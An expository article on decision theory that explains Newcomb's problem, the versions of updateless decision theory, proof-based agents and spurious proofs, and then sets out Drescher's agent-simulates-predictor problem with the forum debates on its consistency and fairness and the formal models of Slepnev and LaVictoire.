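# The Agent-Simulates-Predictor Problem and the Limits of Updateless Reasoning

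## Background: Newcomb's problem, updateless decision theory and agents that act on proofs

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. It is a version of an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which the agent has more computing power than the party that predicts its choice. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which dates from 2009, handles Newcomb's problem well but does badly on this version. Most work on the subject comes from LessWrong, an online forum, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Much of this work treats agents as computer programs, so that one can prove theorems about what they do.

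### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor, often called Omega, forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent can then take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

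| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the box, so if the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes and, against a good predictor, usually gets $1,000.

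Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an action by the payoff an agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent would expect $990,000 if it learned that it had one-boxed and $11,000 if it learned that it had two-boxed, so an EDT agent one-boxes.

Defenders of two-boxing reply that the puzzle rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can rig a dilemma to favour any rule. A predictor could, for instance, pay only those agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to its forecast of the agent's decision, however the agent reaches it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

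The predictor can be an ordinary person. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, with the twin as the predictor.

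### Updateless decision theory

Under both CDT and EDT, the agent first takes account of everything it has observed and then looks for the best action. The counterfactual mugging problem shows how this can lose the agent money. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent that follows CDT or EDT and has just seen heads keeps its money, since the $10,000 was available only on tails. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be one that pays, because paying gains it $4,950 on average. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an article in the LessWrong wiki, classes this as dynamic inconsistency, because followers of CDT and EDT would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked early enough, but refuse when the payment is due.

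In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed leaving out updating. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The agent then considers what would follow from each output S could return on X. Some consequences are physical, and others are purely logical. If another program, such as a predictor's accurate model of the agent, always gives the same output as S, then its output changes along with S's, wherever it runs and even if there is no causal link between them.

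McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the first version, now known as UDT 1 or UDT 1.0, as a formula. On input X the agent returns the output Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E runs over the possible histories of the world, or of all the worlds the agent cares about. U(E) is how much the agent values history E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E is the real history if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The agent uses X only to identify which input it is choosing an output for. It doesn't use X to rule out worlds in which it received a different input, so after seeing heads in the counterfactual mugging, it still counts the $10,000 it would get on tails, and it pays.

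UDT depends heavily on the function M, which Dai left unspecified. He called it a "mathematical intuition" and treated it as a placeholder, because it has to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what the agent knows but that the agent has not worked out. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Cole Wyeth (2025) still sees no satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty and considers that a problem for standard UDT.

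In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares two possible outputs. If it returns "one-box", then under M an accurate predictor very likely forecast "one-box", so the box is full and the payoff is $1,000,000. If it returns "two-box", the likely forecast is "two-box" and the payoff is $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value as long as forecasts are right more than 50.05% of the time. This result depends on M linking the forecast to the output. If the forecast were a fixed fact in M, the same for both outputs, the same formula would favor two-boxing by $1,000, as for a CDT agent.

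Within a year, Dai found a fault in UDT 1.0: the agent optimises one output at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the LessWrong wiki, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.0 agent that has seen heads has to guess what it would have chosen on tails. If it assigns a 90% prior probability to choosing $10 on tails, then choosing $10 now is worth $9 on average and choosing $20 is worth $2, so it chooses $10.

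UDT 1.1 removes the guesswork by choosing a whole policy, a rule *f* that fixes an output for every possible input. The agent finds the policy with the highest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

before it looks at its input at all, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it has. In the coin example the policy "$20 on heads, $20 on tails" beats the other three, so the agent always takes $20. The case that led Dai to the repair needs a policy whose outputs differ. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 only if they pick different options, A and B, without communicating. "Choose A if your number is 1, otherwise B" solves it, and an agent that searches over policies can find that rule.

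In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a general reason to choose among policies: an agent that does so can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, because "do what is best given what I see" is itself a policy, but the reverse is not true. They separate this idea from the other half of UDT, which is that the agent should suppose a change in its algorithm's output rather than in one physical act. One-boxing requires only this supposition about the algorithm's output, while counterfactual mugging requires both ideas.

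Neither version accounts for the time an agent spends thinking. In January 2011 Dai sent a private mailing list a third design, UDT 2, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* (Dai, 2019). He had in mind agents that face each other with very unequal amounts of computing time. A UDT 2 agent chooses both a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. Its mathematical intuition runs continuously, and at intervals the agent interrupts it to ask what would follow from becoming each candidate program now. One candidate is always equivalent to "think for another period and ask again", which lets the agent choose to keep deliberating. Dai gave no exact formulation, and when he reposted the idea he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently".

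### Proof, soundness and consistency

One way to make UDT precise is to drop the mathematical intuition and let the agent act only on what it can prove. Defining such an agent requires a few notions from logic.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite series of such derivations, which a computer can check line by line. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual system for reasoning about whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and the steps they take when they run, so PA can also express statements such as "this program returns 2". ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is a far stronger system.

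"PA proves that X" means that a proof of X from PA's axioms exists, though finding it may be impractical. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Only finitely many proofs are shorter than a given limit, so a program can go through all of them, but their number grows exponentially with the limit. An agent with more computing power can search longer proofs.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, since a consistent system can still prove something false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. ZFC, however, proves that PA is sound and therefore consistent.

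Another rule of logic, that everything follows from a contradiction, causes trouble for agents in particular. It means that "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. So once PA proves that an agent will not press a button, PA also proves that if the agent presses it, the agent becomes a billionaire, and that if the agent presses it, the agent becomes a pauper.

### Agents that act on proofs

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe the proof-based agent as a short algorithm. Write A() for the action that the agent's program returns and U() for the payoff that the world's program returns. The agent has the source code of both, its own included, which a standard theorem of computability theory allows. It then proceeds as follows:

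1. List the possible payoffs from highest to lowest.
2. Start with the highest payoff. For each action in turn, look for a proof in PA that if A() is this action, then U() is this payoff.
3. On finding such a proof, take the action it mentions and stop.
4. If there is none, move down to the next payoff. If the whole list yields nothing, take a default action.

In this form, the agent considers proofs of every length. To determine that no proof exists, it would need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice and do not propose to run the agent. An earlier agent, described in Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), can in principle run on an ordinary computer. It searches proofs up to a maximum length, then takes the action for which it has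 proved the highest payoff.

Newcomb's problem becomes a program of three lines, in which the predictor forecasts the agent by calling the agent's own code:

```
opaque box = 1,000,000 if A() is "one-box", otherwise 0
if A() is "one-box":  U() = opaque box
if A() is "two-box":  U() = opaque box + 1,000
```

The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. It could get that much only by two-boxing while the opaque box was full. But the first and third lines call the same function and receive the same answer, so two-boxing leaves the opaque box empty, and the search finds no proof for either action. The agent then looks for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000. If A() is "one-box", the first line fills the box and the second pays out its contents, so PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The proof is a few steps long and doesn't depend on the agent's own code.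 The agent therefore one-boxes and receives $1,000,000.

This account doesn't explain why the search never finds a worthless proof that some action yields $1,001,000. The agent takes only one of the two actions, so any "if" statement about the other has a false premise and is true whatever payoff it mentions. Slepnev gives an answer that he himself finds very weird. If there were such a proof, the agent would act on it and make the premise true. If PA is sound, the conclusion would then be true too, and the program would pay out a sum that it never pays. So no such proof exists. For an agent with a length limit, PA only needs to be consistent. The agent's whole run is finite, so PA can verify it step by step and prove what the agent outputs, and a false theorem about that output would make PA inconsistent.

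Slepnev derives a deterministic sense of "could" from this. The agent knows all of its own code and the world's, but it still considers both actions and cannot work out in advance that one of them is impossible. To rule out an action, it would have to know that its search will find no unwelcome proofs. That requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove.

### Spurious proofs

The argument just given depends on the order of the search. A slightly different agent might look for a payoff for each action, accept the first one it can prove, and then compare the payoffs. Suppose that early in its search it finds a proof that it will two-box. PA then proves that if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0, because the premise is false. The agent compares this $0 with the $1,000 it can prove for two-boxing, and it two-boxes, which makes the original theorem true. PA has proved nothing false,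 but the agent has lost $999,000 because of a spurious proof, one that has no bearing on what one-boxing would have brought. The proof is also self-fulfilling, since accepting it leads the agent to two-box.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the danger. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an adviser who is nearly certain that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2, it gets 5. An agent that trusts this adviser takes action 2. Both of the adviser's statements are then true, the first because the agent does not take action 1, so scoring the adviser on accuracy would never reveal the fault.

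Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, blocks such proofs with a rule he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some particular action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. Slepnev calls this playing "chicken with the universe". If the check finds no such proof, the agent looks for a payoff for each action and picks the action with the highest.

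In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the world program alone that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it would have proved that the agent does not one-box, since one-boxing cannot yield both sums. The rule would then make the agent one-box immediately, and PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, therefore, each action has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. Slepnev first wrote that a second provable payoff would make the system inconsistent, and a reader corrected him to "unsound". The difference matters when the agent uses an oracle, because PA can prove that a proof exists but often cannot prove that none does. PA may therefore be unable to prove what the agent does, and so may never derive the contradiction.

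The rule also prevents PA from proving that the agent will one-box. Such a proof would amount to a proof that the agent will not two-box, and the agent would respond by two-boxing. ZFC, however, can prove that the agent one-boxes, because it proves that PA is sound and therefore that the check finds nothing.

The highest-payoff-first agent can do without the extra rule only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Suppose the algorithm is asked which action would be best for that program, and it checks "Med" before "High". PA easily proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that returning "Med" would yield 3, and the algorithm recommends "Med". An agent reasoning about itself would act on that theorem and so make it false, but this program returns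 "Low" whatever the algorithm recommends, so the mistake is never corrected.

Even when it reasons about itself, the agent can do no better than the best payoff it can prove in PA. When Newcomb's problem is written as a program, the proof is easy to find because the predictor runs the agent's own code, so the prediction must match the agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak to prove what the agent needs when other parties are also searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

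## The problem: a predictor weaker than the agent

A predictor that forecasts the agent by running the agent's own code needs at least as much computing power as the agent. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed the Agent-Simulates-Predictor problem (usually abbreviated ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can run the predictor, but the predictor cannot run the agent. Drescher distilled it from prisoner's dilemma scenarios that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. That November, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), listed it among the open problems of decision theory in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, and in 2011 he published Drescher's full statement.

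### Drescher's argument

The agent-simulates-predictor problem has the same boxes and payoffs as Newcomb's problem. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and computing power, and it predicts the agent's choice by reasoning from these facts. Such reasoning can be reliable even though it skips most of the computation, just as anyone can tell that 7,381,265 × 48 is even without multiplying it out. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program before it chooses.

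The argument that this agent loses the million goes as follows:

1. The agent can compute the prediction, and it does so before choosing.
2. Once the agent has computed the prediction, it assigns that prediction a probability of 1, whichever action it then supposes itself to take.
3. With the prediction fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent two-boxes.
4. The predictor knows how the agent reasons and can work all of this out.
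5. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The predictor can finish this reasoning before it has settled on a forecast, because the agent two-boxes whatever its simulation shows. If the agent computes that the box is full, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. If it computes that the box is empty, it compares $0 with $1,000. In a 2023 comment on cousin_it's post, Dai described the predictor as reasoning that a UDT agent with enough computing power will inevitably simulate it and update on the result, and that two-boxing will then look better to the agent whatever the result is.

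The argument depends on the probability being exactly 1, because conditioning a statement of probability 1 on anything else that might be true leaves it at 1. In UDT's formula, the function M therefore gives no weight to any history in which the predictor made the other forecast, whichever of its two outputs the agent considers. A UDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem only because M links the forecast to the output, and here the agent's own computation has removed that link.

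The predictor's forecast, the agent's simulation of the predictor, and the agent's arithmetic are all correct. Yet a program that only returns "one-box" earns $1,000,000, a thousand times as much as the agent, because the predictor can immediately tell what the program will do and fills the box.

### Why the result is surprising

More information normally does no harm to someone who can ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Suppose an agent can learn something, free of charge, before it acts. Let *s* run over the possible states of the world, *e* over the things the agent might learn and *a* over its actions. Without the information, the most the agent can expect is

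V₀ = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), summing over *s*.

With the information, the agent can choose a different action for each *e*, and it expects

V₁ = Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ P(*s* | *e*) × U(*a*, *s*)], where the outer sum is over *e* and the inner sum is over *s*.

Good's theorem is that V₁ is never smaller than V₀. Whatever *e* the agent learns, it can still take the action that looked best before it learned *e*, so its best action given *e* is worth at least as much as that one. Averaged over every *e*, the original action is worth V₀.

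Running the predictor's program is a calculation rather than an observation, but the agent does not know the result beforehand, so the theorem seems to apply. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full. An agent that one-boxes without computing the forecast expects $1,000,000 × *q*. An agent that computes the forecast and then two-boxes expects $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. On this reckoning, computing the forecast is worth $1,000, whatever *q* is.

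The calculation wrongly assumes that *q* is the same for both agents. Good's proof takes the probabilities of the states to be the same whether or not the agent gets the information. In ASP, the predictor fills the box after working out whether the agent will compute the forecast and what it will then do. So *q* is 1 for an agent that foreseeably stays ignorant and one-boxes, and 0 for one that foreseeably computes the forecast and two-boxes, which means that computing the forecast costs the agent $999,000.

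The loss comes from a decision rule that predictably uses the agent's computing power, not from the power itself. A program with access to an enormous computer could return "one-box" without switching the computer on, and it would get the million. A CDT agent loses nothing by computing the forecast, because it would two-box even without knowing it.

A reader suggested an easy remedy to Slepnev (cousin_it). The agent could see that predicting Omega will lead it to two-box, and choose not to predict Omega. Slepnev replied that the challenge is to create a general theory that solves the problem automatically, not to solve this one problem. He wrote that the existing formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". Nesov has since come to prefer a version of ASP in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and may ignore the result if it does. The predictor could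 then foresee that an agent will hold back in one of these ways.

The failure is especially odd in UDT because Dai built the theory to stop agents from acting on information when ignoring it would be better. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent sees that it has lost the toss and pays anyway. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, it leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million in the other box, because the predictor puts the million there only for agents that do so. The same reader therefore asked why a UDT agent wouldn't one-box in ASP, whatever the simulation showed, for the sake of the possible worlds in which the box is full.

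Dai answers that UDT 1.1 "is not updateless with regard to logical facts". The agent does not update on its observations, but it learns the forecast by calculating it, and the function M incorporates the results of such calculations as they arrive.

In discussing a related theory, Drescher had already doubted that much could depend on this distinction. If someone gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, which reports that it is true, it is unclear whether the person has learned a mathematical fact by reasoning or by looking at a screen. Or suppose the predictor has simulated enough of the universe to establish that there is $1,000,000 in the box, and tells the agent so. Without looking, the agent then knows the contents as a mathematical consequence of the laws of physics and the initial conditions. If Drescher is right, a UDT agent responds to the same fact in two ways, taking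 one box when it sees that the box is full and two when it calculates this.

### Is the story consistent?

Some early readers thought that ASP contradicts itself. They argued that the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's two-boxing, yet the agent two-boxes only because it assumes that the predictor would do the same thing whatever the agent did.

Both can be true, because the events that actually occur are consistent with each other. The predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the agent computes this and takes both boxes. The agent's assumption is about what would have happened if it had one-boxed, which it doesn't do. Even if the assumption is wrong, it is an error in the agent's reasoning and doesn't make the events contradictory.

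The agent runs the predictor, but the predictor can reach a conclusion about the agent by reasoning about it rather than running it, much as one can tell whether a product is even without multiplying it out. The two therefore don't get stuck waiting for each other to finish.

Another reason to call Drescher's statement incomplete is that requiring the forecast to be correct does not always determine what the predictor does. An agent that can compute the forecast can respond to it in four ways, and two of them leave the predictor's behavior undetermined.

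| The agent's response to the forecast it computes | Correct forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box either way | "One-box" | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box either way | "Two-box" | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expects | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of what the predictor expects | None | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The UDT agent in Drescher's argument two-boxes either way, so the gap doesn't affect it. But a full statement of the problem needs a rule for the other cases, because an agent with more computing power than the predictor can make any forecast false by doing the opposite.

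Drescher faced the same difficulty with transparent boxes, where the agent can see what the predictor has done and defy it. In his book *Good and Real* (2006), the predictor simulates what the agent would do if it saw $1,000,000 in the box, and puts the money there only if the simulated agent one-boxes. An agent that always defies the apparent prediction would two-box on seeing the million, so it finds an empty box, one-boxes and gets nothing. Drescher points out that this is consistent with the rules, because the predictor does not have to forecast what the agent will do when it sees an empty box.

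The same rule would complete ASP, with "compute" in place of "see". A simpler rule is that the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't reach a conclusion. Defying the predictor is a poor plan under either rule, because the agent gets nothing unless the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing. Defiance would beat plain one-boxing only if that happened more than 1,000 times out of 1,001.

### The case for two-boxing

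Causal decision theorists can reply that the agent is right to take both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever was inside, because that always brings another $1,000. The agent in ASP already knows everything this friend knows, whereas in Newcomb's problem it can only imagine the friend's advice.

On this view, one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. They got the million because they are the kind of agent the predictor expected to one-box, and the money was already in the box when they chose. Choosing one box cost them $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that one-boxers leave with more money but still holds that two-boxing is rational.

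The argument that the box's contents are already settled defends CDT as well in ASP as it does in Newcomb's problem. CDT agents take both boxes in both problems, so ASP gives their critics no new objection. The argument is less useful for defending UDT, which takes one box in Newcomb's problem even though the contents are just as settled there. A defender of UDT who uses the argument to justify two-boxing in ASP has to explain why it doesn't also justify two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

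The causal theorist and the critic also agree about what to do before the prediction. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent able to commit itself at that stage should commit to one-boxing, since the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. Both camps, if designing an agent for ASP in advance, would build one that foreseeably takes one box. They disagree about whether that agent has any reason to take one box when it chooses.

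Drescher thinks that a disposition acquired in advance is not enough of a reason to one-box. Some dispositions work by removing the later choice, as when someone hands the decision to a machine. Otherwise, the agent in front of the boxes still has to decide whether to act as it has trained itself to, and Drescher sees no good explanation of why the earlier training should matter to that decision. A theory that recommends one-boxing therefore needs a reason that is present in the situation at the time of choice. In Newcomb's problem, UDT's reason is that the forecast depends on the agent's output.

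Nesov defended two-boxing in ASP on this ground. In the discussion of cousin_it's list, he objected that the predictor in ASP is in effect a rock. Its prediction does not depend on the agent's decision, and the problem statement merely stipulates, by an argument outside the predictor's own decision process, that it predicts two-boxing. On this view, an agent facing such a predictor should take both boxes. If this is right, UDT can consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and two-box in ASP, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision only in Newcomb's problem.

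Drescher granted that the forecast does not depend on the decision in UDT's sense. But he considered it an open question whether that is the right sense to use in making decisions, and he called UDT's own verdict "insufficient reason to agree". Nesov answered that an argument about UDT's verdict doesn't refute the reasons behind it, which might turn out to be strong enough to settle this case too.

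Slepnev sided with Drescher, because a human like himself can win in this situation and UDT can't. Nesov thought the comparison proved nothing, because the human and the UDT agent face different problems. The human's box is full and the UDT agent's is empty, and the statement of ASP fixes which agent gets which. Someone could just as well draw up a list that assigns a million dollars to left-handed people. Learning from the list that left-handed people get more money wouldn't give anyone a reason to do anything in particular.

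In a 2023 comment, Dai replies to the rock example. A rock would be the same whichever agent faced it, but this predictor makes its forecast by reasoning about the agent's decision theory, so the forecast changes if a different program takes the agent's place. This distinguishes ASP from an arbitrary list, because the predictor's reasoning makes the box's contents depend on what the program will do. It doesn't fully answer Nesov, however. He could accept that the forecast depends on which program the agent is and still deny that this particular program, having computed the forecast, can affect it.

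Much depends on what an agent supposes when it considers an action it will not take. Schwarz raises this question about functional decision theory, the close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. In their theory, the agent supposes a mathematical falsehood, namely that its decision procedure returns a different output. Schwarz finds no account of how to compute probabilities under this supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap. He asks why the agent doesn't suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option", which could be true without any change in mathematics.

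In ASP, his suggestion helps only if the UDT agent disregards its earlier calculation that the box is empty. The predictor fills the box for agents who foreseeably one-box, so an agent that supposes it is one of them and disregards the calculation should expect the million. If it keeps the result, it still expects $0 from one-boxing. Neither kind of supposition determines when an agent should disregard something it has calculated.

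### Fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor responds only to the decision it forecasts. Leong (2018), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, doubted that this defence works for ASP. A predictor that can foresee only the decisions of agents below a certain complexity may mispredict others, so the outcome can depend on the agent's algorithm as well as its decision.

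A problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does and not on how it computes what to do. A problem in which the predictor rewards only agents that choose alphabetically is unfair by this definition, since another agent might pick the same option for a different reason and get nothing.

Two programs can both one-box in ASP and receive different amounts. The plain program just returns "one-box". The scrambling program starts from a given number, applies a complicated function to it a trillion times, and then one-boxes if the result is even and two-boxes if it is odd. The result happens to be even. The predictor can carry out only a million steps and knows of no shortcut. It foresees what the plain program will do and fills the box, but it can conclude nothing about the scrambling program, so it leaves that program's box empty. The plain program gets $1,000,000 and the scrambling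 program gets $0, so ASP is unfair by the definition.

A different rule for doubtful cases would still be unfair, only in a different way. Suppose the predictor fills the box when it can't tell what a program will do. A scrambling program whose result is odd takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, while a program that simply returns "two-box" gets $1,000. If the predictor tosses a coin instead, the scrambling one-boxer gets $500,000 on average, half as much as the plain one-boxer.

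A better predictor would not prevent two agents from receiving different sums for the same act, so long as it always produces a forecast and the agent has enough computing power to run it. If the predictor is right about at least the two simplest programs, which just return "one-box" and "two-box", we can construct a contrary program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the forecast. If the forecast is "two-box", the contrary program takes one box and gets $0, while the simple one-boxer gets $1,000,000. If the forecast is "one-box", the contrary program takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, while the simple two-boxer gets $1,000.

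The contrary program would have acted differently if the forecast had been different, so one might object that it does not really act like the simple one. This objection does not apply to the scrambling program, which does not use the forecast.

There are two ways to remove the unfairness, but each also removes the problem. The predictor could ignore the agent and always fill the box or always leave it empty, but then it would not be predicting anything. Or it could have enough computing power to run every agent to the end. It would then predict the scrambling program correctly too, and the payoff would depend only on the agent's choice, as in Newcomb's problem.

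Some limited predictors are less unfair than others. Suppose a predictor runs the agent for a fixed number of steps and assumes that an agent still running at that point will two-box. The payoff then depends on what the agent chooses and how long it takes, and an agent never does worse by making the same choice sooner. This is much less unfair than rewarding agents for choosing by alphabetical order. Designers could aim for agents that do well on every problem of this kind, just as they aim for agents that do well when only the choice counts. In ASP, the payoff depends on how easily someone else can predict what the agent will do, which is harder to measure.

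Strictly speaking, the answer to Leong's question is no. But this does not excuse the UDT agent's low payoff, because the predictor correctly foresees that it will two-box. If only agents whose choices the predictor can foresee were allowed to play, every one-boxer would get $1,000,000 and every two-boxer $1,000, so the payoff would depend only on the choice. The UDT agent would still be allowed to play and would still get $1,000.

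The unfairness does affect how the agent could do better. The agent has to one-box in a way that a weaker reasoner can follow, which limits how it may think as well as what it may do. If a stray error made it return "one-box" after its usual calculations, the predictor would not have foreseen the error, and the agent would open an empty box.

In his replies to Leong, Dai saw little point in the definition. He considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and Drescher devised ASP to capture something about bargaining, where another player tries to predict the agent. Leong answered that life can be unfair, so a realistic problem isn't necessarily a fair one. He noted that in some games, players have a reason to get rid of anyone who becomes too rational. He wanted to define a class of problems on which a single algorithm could do as well as possible, and he expected that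 an algorithm that did well on ASP would do badly on other problems.

Dai disagreed with that expectation. Suppose one decision theory does well on problems like ASP and badly elsewhere, and another does the reverse. An agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that does well on that kind. This procedure is itself a decision theory, and it should do well on both kinds.

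The weakness of the argument is its assumption that the combined agent will get what the specialist would have got. This is guaranteed in a fair problem, since the two act alike. But in ASP, the predictor also has to foresee how the combined agent decides what kind of problem it faces. If that step is long and intricate, or if the agent computes the forecast along the way, the predictor may leave the box empty even though the specialist would have won. Dai's procedure can therefore work only if the sorting is quick and easy to follow. Dai thought that UDT 2, his theory in which the agent can decide how long to think, does better on ASP than UDT 1.1, though it was less elegant than he had hoped.

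Slepnev, who also joined the discussion, had found three basically equivalent classes of problem that are fair to UDT: single-player games written as trees of choices, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic (the logic of what a formal system can prove). ASP doesn't fit any of them. He had found no fair class of ordinary programs, which have no oracle and take time to run, and he agreed with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair "in spirit". Another participant thought ASP looks fair if the agent and the predictor meet many times, because the predictor can then learn what the agent does without understanding its code.

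An agent can win a problem even if the problem is unfair. ASP and the alphabetical problem are both unfair, but the plain program wins the first and agents that choose alphabetically win the second. To win the alphabetical problem, an agent has to stop choosing options for their consequences. To win ASP, it has to one-box in a way the predictor can foresee, but the problem doesn't rule out an agent that one-boxes because it has compared the consequences, as long as the comparison is short enough for the predictor to follow.

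The reverse can also happen. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Identity and quining in UDT*, one participant describes a problem in which Omega simulates some decision theory, XDT, and penalises the agent for making the same decision. The problem is fair because the penalty depends only on what the agent decides. But a deterministic agent that follows XDT always incurs the penalty, while an agent that decides differently avoids it. The participant notes that no decision theory can be best on all problems, and that we can at most hope for one that is best on some reasonable class of them.

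If that class contained only fair problems, it would leave out much more than ASP. Newcomb's problem is fair when the predictor is perfect or when its errors affect all agents equally. But human predictors make mistakes and find some people easier to read than others, so two people who would both take one box may get different sums.

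## Formal models: stronger axioms against more computing power

Drescher's argument requires the agent and the predictor each to reach a firm conclusion about the other. The formal models make this possible by giving the agent more computing power and the predictor stronger axioms. The agent can then simulate the predictor step by step. The predictor's axioms include or imply that the agent's proof system is reliable, so the predictor can deduce what the agent will do without following the agent's much longer search.

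### Slepnev's model

Slepnev built the first such model in 2011. The agent is the one from his 2010 post, limited to proofs of up to M symbols. The predictor goes through every proof of up to N symbols and fills or empties the box according to the forecast it proves. M is so much larger than N that the agent can write out the predictor's entire run as a proof. The predictor has one extra axiom, that the agent's proof system is consistent.

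The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box holds some sum X. The predictor doesn't need to know what X is.
2. The agent will therefore prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + $1,000.
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. It takes the action with the highest proved payoff, so it must also have proved that one-boxing yields at least X + $1,000.
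4. The agent's run is finite, so its proof system can verify the run and prove that the agent one-boxes. The system then proves two different payoffs for the same run, which is a contradiction.
5. The extra axiom rules out a contradiction, so the agent two-boxes.

This proof is short because it doesn't reproduce the agent's search. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. The agent then proves that one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000, and takes both boxes.

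One reader of Slepnev's post suggested that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage, but also noted that giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor's system would make both systems inconsistent. The inconsistency follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states for every sufficiently strong theory whose axioms a program can list.

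To see why, suppose that each system proves the other consistent. If the agent's system contained a contradiction, the predictor's system could check the derivation and prove that the agent's system is inconsistent. It already proves the opposite, so it would be inconsistent too. The agent's system can carry out this reasoning. Since one of its axioms is that the predictor's system is consistent, it can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. The same argument works with the roles reversed.

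### LaVictoire's lemma

In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire restated the trade-off using PA and ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. He first gave the agent ZFC and the predictor PA with more computing power, then reversed the assignment. Both results depend on the same lemma. Here A()=1 means one-boxing and A()=2 means two-boxing.

**Lemma.** Suppose that the program A returns 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a short proof that A stops within T steps. Then ZFC has a short proof that A()=1 if and only if PA proves that A()=1.

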